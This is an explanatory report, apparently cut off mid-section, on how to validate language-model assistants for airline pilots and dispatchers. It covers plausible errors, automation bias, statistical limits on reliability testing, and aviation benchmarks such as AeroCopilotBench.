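# Validating an AI assistant for pilots and dispatchers when its errors can look like competent advice

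## The assistant's job, and why its mistakes can pass for good advice

AI assistants for aviation give pilots or flight dispatchers information or recommendations and leave the deciding and the flying to people. Many of the newer ones use a language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text and writes its answers in ordinary sentences. Aircraft makers, software companies and research centres are trying these assistants in cockpits and airline operations rooms. Before an airline relies on one, somebody has to show that it does its job. Plausible errors make this hard. A plausible error is wrong or incomplete advice that a competent user could take for correct without checking it. The advice reads well and fits what any trained pilot knows about flying, but it is wrong for the particular aircraft, airport or time.

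### Who does what on an airline flight

Two pilots fly an airliner. The captain commands the first officer, but rank does not determine who does which task. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described how they divide the work in a safety alert, *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)* (2015). At any moment, one pilot is the pilot flying, who manages the aircraft's path and speed and stays engaged even while the autopilot has control. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and its systems, keeps up with instructions from air traffic control, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. The pilots can swap roles with a spoken handover.

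The FAA also advises airlines not to load the pilot flying with tasks unrelated to the flight path, so the pilot monitoring will usually be the one who types questions to an assistant. This is awkward because the pilot monitoring is also the crew's main defence against error. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring*, a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists cross-checking for errors among the role's central duties. Much of the checking between two pilots is informal. In *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Sami Makaleinen gives examples as small as one pilot asking the other about a strange noise or about what the controller just said.

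The third person is the dispatcher, who works on the ground, planning the route, the fuel and the alternate airports, then following the flight until it lands. In the US, FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the captain and dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight, and requires the dispatcher to cancel or replan it if either thinks it cannot continue safely. Both sign the release, and eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to sign only if both believe the flight is safe. In some other countries, the legal responsibility stays with the captain and the airline.

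Dispatchers also advise crews in the air, and their advice could be wrong long before AI. FAA's *AC 120-101 CHG 1* describes what US accident investigators recommended after Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in 2000. They wanted inspectors to check that dispatchers properly support a crew with a malfunction, and airlines to stop suggesting that such a flight continue for the sake of the schedule.

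### Where an assistant can enter

A pilot who sees an unfamiliar warning has to find the right procedure in several thousand pages of manuals. An assistant can search them and write an answer from the passages it retrieves, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It can also propose a fault that would explain a list of symptoms. When a flight cannot reach its destination, the assistant can rank the airports within reach by weather, runway and fuel. Before departure, it can summarize a long list of NOTAMs, the official notices of temporary changes and hazards such as a closed runway. For the dispatcher, it can flag anything in a flight plan that looks inconsistent.

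Conventional software already does parts of this job. A landing-distance calculator, for example, has fixed input fields and uses a fixed table, and it gives no result if the pilot leaves out the aircraft's weight. A language model accepts almost any question and nearly always returns an answer, which is most of its appeal but also the reason its mistakes can pass for good advice.

An assistant of this sort does not replace a pilot. Airlines and manufacturers have an interest in smaller crews, but as Communications of the ACM reported, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in June 2025 that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot at the controls in cruise is as safe as flying with two. With an assistant, the crew still makes the decision but arrives at it differently. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* raises the worry that a pilot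 or controller who makes the final choice, but no longer works out the options, may become less engaged. Pilots seem to sense this risk. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a demonstrator that recommends diversion airports and alternative routes, and according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, pilots wanted to know why the system preferred an option and what its limits were before they would rely on it.

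### What is on sale and what is in trial

In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) found more than a dozen companies working on AI for cockpits. The count includes companies making other tools, such as camera systems that spot hazards in the air, so fewer are working on advisory assistants. By late 2026, much of what the industry had announced was still some way from being used by crews.

Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes charts and flight-planning software, launched a feature for pilots called ClearNOTAMs in July 2026. It writes plain-language summaries of coded notices and shows the originals alongside so that pilots can compare them. The company's newer Airflow agents are for the operations room. One evaluates possible responses when aircraft or crews are out of place, and the others deal with crew schedules. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026) reported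 in October that the company was still looking for airlines to join a development phase and expected a broader rollout early in 2027.

The agreement that Airbus (2026) announced in May with the French AI company Mistral is further from cockpit use. Work on technical documents is a prominent part of it. Airbus says only that it will explore uses on board, and its example is automatic object recognition. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) describes help for pilots as one of the early aims, but Airbus announced no cockpit product with the deal.

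Other systems have gone through some kind of trial, but that doesn't mean they passed. EASA (2025) hosted a presentation by the Lufthansa Group on a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model, which the group was investigating with the agency under an innovation partnership. EASA's account gives no results. A year later the agency picked ten finalists from 50 entries for its AI Olympics, and conference visitors voted on the medals. One finalist was FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, which helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In its investor brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, Kairós states that it validated the system in an Airbus A350 simulator, but it doesn't give the number of pilots, the number of errors or any other result.

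DLR (2025) had 21 commercial pilots fly three situations in a simulator, with and without AIR-DA, a cockpit assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. DLR announced the study before analyzing the results. In August and September 2026, the Californian company Beacon AI flew its assistant, Murdock, on US Air Force tankers. Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) relays the company's figures of five flights, three aircraft and 20 hours, which do not measure how much of the advice was right.

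### Failures that show, and errors that read well

Cockpit monitoring depends on signs that pilots can see or hear. A warning sounds when an autopilot disconnects, and the altimeter moves if the autopilot stays connected but lets the aircraft sink. FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017), which gives guidance on cockpit procedures, asks airlines to define in advance how large a deviation matters, what the pilot monitoring should call out and when that pilot should take over. In its example, the pilot monitoring calls out that the aircraft is one dot high on the glidepath display, and the pilot flying corrects. After two calls without a response, the pilot monitoring may take control and abandon the landing.

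A glidepath display shows pilots how far they are off the glidepath, but no cockpit instrument shows how wrong a recommendation is, so there is no threshold for a callout. The FAA makes the general point that pilots cannot intervene in a problem until they recognise it correctly.

Older automation can also fail without obvious signs. Crews misjudge which autopilot mode is active, and the FAA warns that the effect of a wrong selection may appear only some time later. But the active mode is displayed in front of both pilots, who are trained to read it, while the assumptions behind an assistant's answer are visible only if its designers display them.

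The assistant's track record on other questions is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of AI models as "jagged", because leading systems do some difficult tasks very well and fail at simpler ones. An assistant that can explain an obscure hydraulic fault may therefore misread a runway table, which a human colleague with the same knowledge would probably read correctly. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), which reports on a meeting of about 240 aviation professionals, warns that language models can give incorrect, misleading or out-of-context output. Most of that meeting concerned tools for airline safety departments, which have days to check an analysis, whereas a crew deciding where to land may have minutes.

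### One runway and five wrong answers

Here is an invented case; the aircraft, the airport and the distances are all fictional. A twin-engine jet develops a hydraulic fault in the rain, and the crew considers diverting to a regional airport nearby. The pilot monitoring asks the assistant whether the runway is long enough. The screen shows: *Runway 27, 2,000 m available. Landing distance required 1,800 m, wet, including 15% margin. Suitable.* (The 15 percent is the minimum safety margin that the FAA recommends for landing calculations made in flight.)

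Nothing about this looks odd. It could be wrong in at least five ways, and on the screen they would all look the same.

**Right for another aircraft.** The airline flies a short and a stretched version of this jet. The 1,800 m figure is correct for the short one, but the crew is in the stretched one, which is heavier, lands faster and needs 2,070 m. The two versions share most of their manuals, so a search can easily return the wrong page, and everything on it will sound familiar. Private pilots face the same risk with the Pilot's Operating Handbook (POH), the manufacturer's approved procedures and limits for one aircraft type, because two model years of the same light aeroplane can have different figures.

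The answer can be **out of date**. The runway had 2,000 m available until Monday, when resurfacing closed 300 m of it. The airport issued a NOTAM, but it never reached the assistant's data, so the assistant still gives 2,000 m. The rest of the answer is correct, and a pilot who has landed there before will recognise the 2,000 m and be reassured. Flight Safety Foundation mentions that this error can arise because procedures and infrastructure change after developers build a model, or because data feeds arrive late or incomplete.

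The 1,800 m figure is based on the hardest braking the aircraft can manage. The manual prints that condition beside the figure, but the answer omits it. With the automatic braking setting the crew would normally choose, the aircraft needs 2,185 m. Both figures in the answer come from official documents, so a pilot who rereads it carefully will find no false number.

The assistant can give a wrong number in the correct format. For example, the manual's table might list 2,240 m while the screen shows 1,800 m. Any pilot would immediately reject 18,000 m, but 1,800 m has the right units and rounding and is plausible for a jet of this class. A language model generates numbers much as it generates words, by predicting what is likely to come next, so it can produce a figure that fits the sentence but appears nowhere in the manual.

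The assistant can reason correctly from a false premise. The hydraulic fault has jammed the flaps, the wing panels that let an aircraft fly slowly, almost fully in. The crew has not yet noticed, and the question put to the assistant assumed that the flaps worked. The assistant's answer of 1,800 m is correct for working flaps, but with the flaps jammed the aircraft lands much faster and needs 2,645 m. Conventional automation has made a similar mistake in flight. In 2010 an engine exploded on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, and debris holed fuel tanks and cut hundreds of cables. Communications of the ACM recounts that the aircraft's computers then suggested moving fuel from intact tanks into damaged ones, which would be reasonable if all the tanks were whole. The crew ignored the suggestion and landed safely, but they knew that an engine had just exploded. A crew facing a less obvious fault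 would have less reason to doubt the premise.

These categories are rough, and one answer can go wrong in two of these ways at once, but they are useful because different errors need different checks. A link to the manual page exposes the invented number, and may expose the missing braking condition if the pilot reads the small print. The link is little help when the page is for the wrong version of the aircraft, because the page is genuine and supports the answer. The closed section of runway is listed in the notices, but no document mentions the jammed flaps.

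### Verification, validation and the person who checks

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which shows that it does the job its users need in the conditions they meet. Suppose the specification requires the runway assistant to compare the approved landing distance with the published runway length and report whether the aircraft fits. A test team runs ten thousand comparisons and every one is correct, so the assistant passes verification. On Tuesday, with the resurfacing under way, it will still recommend a runway that is 300 m shorter than its data show, because the specification's author did not think of temporary notices. The tests did not check whether the aircraft could stop on that runway in that day's conditions, which is what the crew needs to know.

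Validation also has to include the crew, because the usual safety argument for an assistant is that a person reviews its advice. Two tendencies weaken that review. With automation bias, people follow a machine's advice, or miss what it omits, without using other available evidence. Experiments have produced this bias in working pilots. Complacency overlaps with it but concerns attention rather than the basis for a decision. People check less as they grow confident in a system that has usually worked. A complacent pilot stops opening the landing tables because the assistant has been right all month. A pilot under automation bias may have the NOTAM about the resurfacing on the tablet and still use the 2,000 m shown by the assistant. *AI in Civil Aviation*, from the pilots' federation IFALPA, uses a broader term, over-reliance, which it describes as excessive or uncritical dependence on automated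 systems.

Flight Safety Foundation suggests mandatory human review before anyone acts on AI output, partly to prevent automation bias. But a reviewer may compare the answer only with the documents it came from, and that check could not detect three of the five errors above (the wrong version of the aircraft, the outdated runway length and the jammed flaps).

Checking every answer in full takes about as long as doing the work without an assistant, which leaves little point in having one. A pilot who remembers two hundred good answers also has a fair reason to check less, so it would be unfair to call this laziness. But the pilot would remember all two hundred as good even if several had been wrong without consequence.

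### Why a safe landing proves so little

The table shows what happens in each version of the invented case if the crew follows the advice and the landing matches the manual's assumptions. Distances are in metres, rounded to the nearest five.

| What lies behind the answer | Required with margin | Needed to stop | Available | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure for the shorter aircraft | 2,070 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 200 |
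| Runway length out of date | 1,800 | 1,565 | 1,700 | 135 |
| Braking condition missing | 2,185 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Wrong number | 2,240 | 1,950 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Flaps jammed | 2,645 | 2,300 | 2,000 | Overrun by 300 |

With the 15 percent margin applied, the runway is too short in every row. In four of the five, the aircraft still stops on the runway because the margin covers the error, so the crew has one more reason to trust the assistant.

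The error still matters because it uses up margin that was there for other things. If the aircraft touches down 150 m further along than the manual assumes, three of those four landings run off the end of the runway. If the advice had been correct, with 2,000 m available and 1,565 m needed to stop, the same late touchdown would have left 285 m. An investigation may well start with the late touchdown, and it might take some time to reach the assistant.

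Besides the margins, mistakes go unnoticed because people see only the result of the option they took, not the one they turned down. Suppose the assistant had wrongly advised that the runway was too short, and the crew had flown another 25 minutes with a hydraulic fault to a bigger airport. They land safely, and nobody learns that the nearer runway was long enough. Similarly, a flight that carries extra fuel because of an airspace restriction that ended last week costs more but arrives on time, so the dispatcher has no particular reason to look into it.

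So a recurring error can persist until someone checks the advice against something other than the flight's outcome. The time before anyone recognises and reports the error is its time to discovery, and some errors in aviation have gone unnoticed for a long time. Flight Safety Foundation's forum concluded that organisations should judge AI by demonstrable safety outcomes. This may well work for software that sorts incident reports, but the outcome of a single landing is weak evidence about the advice given for it, because most wrong answers lead to the same outcome as right ones. Even if all five of Murdock's tanker flights were uneventful, that would be consistent with both faultless advice and a fair amount of bad advice that happened not to matter.

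## How much testing it takes to find a rare, convincing error

Since a safe landing is weak evidence about the advice behind it, testers have to count the wrong answers themselves, and above all the ones that people follow. That number depends on the users as well as on the assistant:

*acted-on error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

The error rate is the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the user recognizes as wrong before acting on them. The rate of harm is the share of answers that are both wrong and acted on, multiplied by the chance that following a wrong answer does damage.

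A buyer who compares assistants on accuracy alone may choose the one that causes more damage. In an invented example, assistant A gets 2% of its answers wrong and its users catch 90% of the mistakes, while assistant B gets 0.5% wrong but its users catch half. Over 10,000 answers, A's users follow 20 of its 200 errors and B's users follow 25 of its 50. If one in a thousand followed errors damages an aircraft, that makes 2 damaged aircraft per million answers with A and 2.5 with B.

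B's users would have to catch 60% of its errors to follow no more errors than A's users do. The catch rate could fall that low even if users stayed just as careful. Suppose 180 of A's 200 errors are obvious and users catch them all, while the other 20 are plausible and users catch none. If the developer then fixes 150 of the obvious errors, the assistant makes a quarter as many errors and the catch rate drops from 90% to 60%, but users still follow the same 20 errors.

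Debugging ordinary software follows a similar pattern, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose total test time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

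The formula leaves out good advice that users reject. A crew that rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but get no benefit from the assistant. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person with an AI adviser ends up right if both were right, if the person rejects bad advice, or if good advice corrects the person's mistake. In the paper's model, people who could hardly tell good advice from bad could still do well by accepting most of it, provided the AI was more accurate than they were. So a trial that reports a high catch rate should also report how much correct advice the pilots rejected.

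### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

People may also check less when an assistant is seldom wrong. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés and judged the applicants' mathematical ability. The study compared their judgments with the applicants' real test scores. Some recruiters worked alone, and the rest received recommendations from an AI of randomly assigned quality, which they were told in advance. Those with the better AI judged less accurately than those with the worse one, spent less time on each résumé, and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which is a concern for airline pilots because they are also highly experienced.

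*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller effect. In 120 simulated missions, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles, with advice that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of the missions. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong advice. They differed only when people could see in detail how the system had calculated its scores. Those people rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable system and 65% from the more reliable one. Even then, the more reliable system probably led to fewer uncaught errors, because the miss rate rose by about half, from 24% to 35%, while the amount of wrong advice fell by more than two thirds. The reversal between A and B is therefore possible but not inevitable, and it requires a large drop in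 the catch rate.

Some older experiments were closer to cockpit work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people do several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored for faults. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability noticed its failures much less often than people whose automation varied in reliability. People noticed nearly every failure when watching the system was their only task, but a pilot monitoring seldom has only one task. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed once. In two of the three versions of the task, more people noticed the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it happened in the last ten. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) found that people got steadily worse at monitoring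 highly reliable automation as they gained experience with it.

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly in visual search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches by 60 people with targets on 10% and on 50% of trials, and attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

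Adding a second person may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempted remedies, including having two people search on the same task. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. In one condition of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), 10% of cases were the rare kind, and people missed more than half of them. Pooling more people's judgments made the result worse because the majority was usually wrong.

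Reading a diversion recommendation is more like checking an AI's code than finding a knife in a suitcase. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee an AI agent that wrote code. Some of the code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the caution prompted by a visible failure fades quickly.

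If an error turns up on 1 flight in 2,000, a pilot would have to fly 2,000 simulated flights, on average, to meet it once. An experimenter who instead plants four errors among twenty pieces of advice raises the prevalence to 20%, and will probably measure a higher catch rate than the same pilots would achieve in service.

### What a clean run of tests supports

If an assistant's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 3. So after *n* independent trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

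As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains for self-driving cars, the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, testers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the bound.

The table shows how much testing different claims need, assuming one answer per flight.

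| Claim: wrong less than once in | Clean answers needed | At 400 flights a day | At 20 flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | Under a day | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 days | 150 days |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 years | 41 years |

A single error in the run raises the last requirement from 300,000 answers to about 474,000.

An expert also has to mark these answers. At ten minutes each, 300,000 answers take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. A plausible error can fool the expert too. If markers miss half of the errors, finding none in 300,000 answers supports only a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 50,000.

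The same rule applies to people. If 24 pilots each face one planted error and all 24 catch it, the true miss rate could still be about 12%, because even at that rate there is a 5% chance that all 24 would catch it. The German Aerospace Center's simulator study of a cockpit assistant was about this size, with 21 pilots. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 pilots with no misses. Giving each of the 24 pilots a dozen errors is not a substitute, because a pilot who checks carefully once will tend to do so again, and anyone who has just caught one error will be looking for the next.

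### How long a recurring error stays in use

Most errors that are too rare to find in testing will be discovered in service, if at all. Suppose an assistant gives a particular wrong answer on 1 flight in 2,000, and a crew that receives it recognises and reports it 1 time in 20. The chance of discovery on each flight is 1/2,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 40,000. If that chance stays the same on every flight, discovery takes 40,000 flights on average. That is 100 days for an airline with 400 flights a day, and about five and a half years for one with 20.

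By then, the assistant has given the wrong answer about 20 times on average, and about 19 crews have not reported it. The wait also varies a lot, with a 5% chance of exceeding 120,000 flights, which would take the large airline 300 days and the small one more than 16 years.

Twenty small airlines with the same assistant make 400 flights a day between them, so they could find the error as fast as the large airline, but only if a report from one reaches the others. If half of the crews who recognise the error ignore the answer without reporting it, the average wait for a first report doubles.

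### Why 300,000 answers may count as far fewer

These calculations treat every trial as independent. Hardware testers can save time by running many units side by side, since each wears out separately. But copies of a language model share the same flaws, so if the crews of a thousand aircraft ask the assistant the same question about the same runway, their answers amount to little more than one trial.

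Test cases also resemble one another. A team might produce 300,000 questions from 3,000 templates by changing the airport and the weight. If all the questions from one template tend to pass or fail together, the team has run only about 3,000 trials, and it can claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. The questions also have to resemble those that crews will ask. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure belongs to a program in a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for applying it to another. An assistant with a clean record at an airline that flies between large hubs may do worse at one that serves mountain airstrips.

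An update that repairs one fault in the model can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and the only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. If a developer releases a new model every three months and the assistant gives one answer on each of an airline's 400 daily flights, each version gives about 36,000 answers before it is replaced. Even if every answer were correct, that record would support a claimed error rate no better than about 1 in 12,000.

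### The limits of testing, and ways around them

Two 1993 papers, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli, made the classic case that testing cannot demonstrate very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for one copy to fail would take about 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing faults along the way and extrapolating the improvement does not make the method feasible either. For one program, they calculated that finding the last fault that mattered would take 340,000 years.

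Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a system has run for some time without failing. An observer who started with no opinion should give it only even odds of running that long again without a failure. If an assistant has answered 300,000 questions correctly, that observer should therefore expect an even chance of at least one wrong answer in the next 300,000.

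Both papers considered requirements such as the one for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An assistant whose advice passes through a crew can be allowed more errors than a flight-control computer. It is also quicker to test. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can process test inputs quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing shrink to 1.32 years. An assistant that gets a few questions per flight is closer to this exception than to a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must judge whether each output is correct. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt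 was now whether the test's own judge could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, which depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather.

Engineers can shorten the testing by counting what they already know. In the method from the 2019 paper on self-driving cars, an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then takes the least favourable result from all the sets of beliefs consistent with that statement. An assessor who needs to show a rate below 1 in 100,000, and is already 80% confident that it is below 1 in a million, would reach 95% confidence after about 173,000 clean trials instead of 300,000. But the 80% needs evidence behind it, and few models similar to a new language model have long service records. Past success with the same development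 method is also weak evidence, because by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short.

The method also needs an accurate record of what went wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that assessors who are unsure which kinds of failure occurred should adopt the lowest confidence that any of the possibilities gives. In its example with two failures, confidence stayed at zero under the most cautious of the four analyses, no matter how many failure-free results followed. Airlines will often face this uncertainty, because nobody grades most of the advice that crews receive.

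A more promising approach is to rely less on the assistant. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate protection. An airline could do the same by letting the assistant find the landing data and then requiring the crew to run the approved landing calculator. Suppose 3,000 error-free answers show that the assistant errs less than once in 1,000, and the calculator step catches all 300 planted errors, showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Together, these bounds put the rate of errors the crew acts on below 1 in 100,000, after 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. The confidence is a little lower, at least 90%, because both bounds have to hold.

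This works only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones, and if the check does not fail on the same cases as the assistant. The second condition is harder to meet than it seems. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are difficult, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams had no contact.

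A second language model that reads the same manual page is therefore a weak check on the first. The landing calculator is a better check, and would expose the wrong number and the missing braking condition in the earlier runway case. But a crew that has not noticed that the flaps are jammed will enter normal flaps, and the calculator's result will match the assistant's.

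## Tests of the model alone on cockpit procedures

The easiest way to count an assistant's errors is to test the model without a crew and mark its work against a manual. This measures the error rate but not the catch rate, though a developer can rerun the test after every update. The number of plausible errors it finds depends on the task, because picking the right answer from four options is much easier than working through an emergency checklist while the instruments change.

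### Multiple-choice tests

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions, asking each question once. Half of the questions concern airport ground operations, and most of the rest concern international or US rules. The test deliberately excludes safety-critical work. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 82.7%. Aviation professionals who tried some of the questions at a conference got about 95%, but they were a small group of volunteers in uncontrolled conditions, so the twelve-point gap is only a rough comparison.

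The individual mistakes reveal more than the scores. In a closer analysis of 31 models, all of them were marked wrong on the same nine questions. Brooker and Hughes concluded that on two of the nine, the models were right and the answer key was wrong. On another, the key was right. A ground operations manual requires a safety cone under the tail of an arriving aircraft, but nearly every model chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice. This small, plausible error looked the same in the scores as the two faulty keys, because in all three cases the models agreed with one another and disagreed with the key, so somebody had to read the source to tell them apart.

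The FAA and the research organisation MITRE have a broader set of tests, ALUE, for evaluating models before they become part of aerospace systems (MITRE, 2025). Besides multiple-choice questions, ALUE includes summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, which are closer to what an assistant does. It uses another language model for some of the grading.

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that several other tests, including OpenAviation, a bank of questions on pilot knowledge, measure what a model knows but not whether it can act on that knowledge. A multiple-choice question describes the problem and includes the correct answer among the options. In an emergency, someone has to work out from the instruments what has failed, find or remember the procedure, carry out perhaps a dozen steps and notice if one of them has not worked.

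Their own results support the objection. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to six of the models they also tested in simulated emergencies. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored about the same on the questions (86.3% and 85.9%), but Qwen succeeded in 18.7% of its emergency runs and DeepSeek in 46.1%.

### Predicting the next second of flight

*PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on predicting an aircraft's next position and attitude, using 708 segments of real flights by two types of light aircraft. The language models did worst in climb and on approach, where their average error rose above 13 on the benchmark's scale, while a specialised forecasting program stayed below 8.

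PilotBench bases 40% of its main score on following instructions and complying with safety rules, but it calculates that part only from whether the fields in the answer are complete, valid and correctly formatted. A high mark on that part mainly shows that other software could read the prediction.

*FLY-EVAL++* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended the same flight data and scored safety separately. The safety score depends on errors in airspeed, altitude and vertical speed. An airspeed prediction within half a knot of the true value gets full marks, and one that is 5 knots out gets none. Of 66 models, 45 failed to produce complete, readable output often enough to qualify. Among the other 21, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro were within a point of each other on general accuracy, but their safety scores were 64.5% and 92.7%. A good average can therefore hide errors in the few quantities that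 matter most. Both tests cover routine flying around an airfield, though, and a language model's prediction of the next second of flight is of little use to a crew.

### A simulated cockpit where one bad action fails the run

AeroCopilotBench is closer to an assistant's job. Each run starts with a message to the model from an imaginary captain, who is flying the aircraft and takes no further part. The model acts as the pilot monitoring. It has at most 48 turns, in which it can read an instrument, set a switch or lever, look up weather, notices, regulations and performance data, and declare that it has finished.

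The simulation hides some facts about the aircraft from the model, such as whether a fire is still burning. It changes these facts only when the model's actions satisfy a rule. For example, if the model does everything on the electrical-fire checklist except switch off the standby battery, the fire continues and the warning stays on. The model can find this out only by reading the warning again.

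The 73 tasks come from 12 emergency and abnormal procedures in two pilot's operating handbooks, one for the single-engine Cessna 172S and one for the Piper PA-44, a light twin. The procedures cover problems including engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not extend. The tasks contain 259 safety constraints, which reduce to 40 distinct rules, each based on a clause in one of the handbooks. Some rules require a particular first action, such as setting the best glide speed after an engine failure. Others prohibit an action altogether (restarting an engine after a fire) or under certain conditions (letting in outside air before a fire is out). One sets a minimum speed. Like a real aircraft, the simulator carries out unsafe actions, and it records them.

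A run succeeds only if the cockpit ends in the required state and the model never breaks a safety constraint. If only the final state counted, a model could shut down the wrong engine, restart it and still pass. A model could do well on the constraints alone by doing very little.

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models three times on each task, for a total of 2,628 runs. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs and solved 53.4% of the tasks all three times. The weakest succeeded in 12.3% of its runs. About two thirds of all failed runs reached the critical goals but left other steps undone. A crew could easily miss such failures because the main problem appears to be solved.

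Models with similar success rates can break safety constraints at very different rates. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max succeeded in 59.4% and 58.9% of their runs, but one broke a safety constraint in 0.5% of runs and the other in 9.6%. A buyer should ask for both the success rate and the rate of safety violations.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Ten of the 73 tasks are electrical fires in the Cessna, and nine of the 12 models each failed all 30 of their runs on those. If each of the 12 procedures counts equally, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls from 72.6% to 65.6%.

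### Good reasons for the wrong action

Four of the models returned text explaining their reasoning. Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs from these models and sorted each unmet goal or broken constraint by whether the text contained a reason for it. The table lists the models from weakest to strongest.

| Model | Success rate | Failed items without a stated reason | Failed items with a stated reason |
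|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12% | 526 | 164 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28% | 241 | 157 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 46% | 109 | 152 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 59% | 114 | 117 |

Failures without a reason are mostly slips, such as a forgotten step. The strongest of the four models had 78% fewer failures without a reason than the weakest, but only 29% fewer with one. About a quarter of the weakest model's failed items came with a reason, compared with half of the strongest model's.

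Many of the models' reasons were sensible in general but contradicted the pilot's operating handbook (POH). In four of the 12 procedures, at least three of the four models departed from the POH for the same kind of reason.

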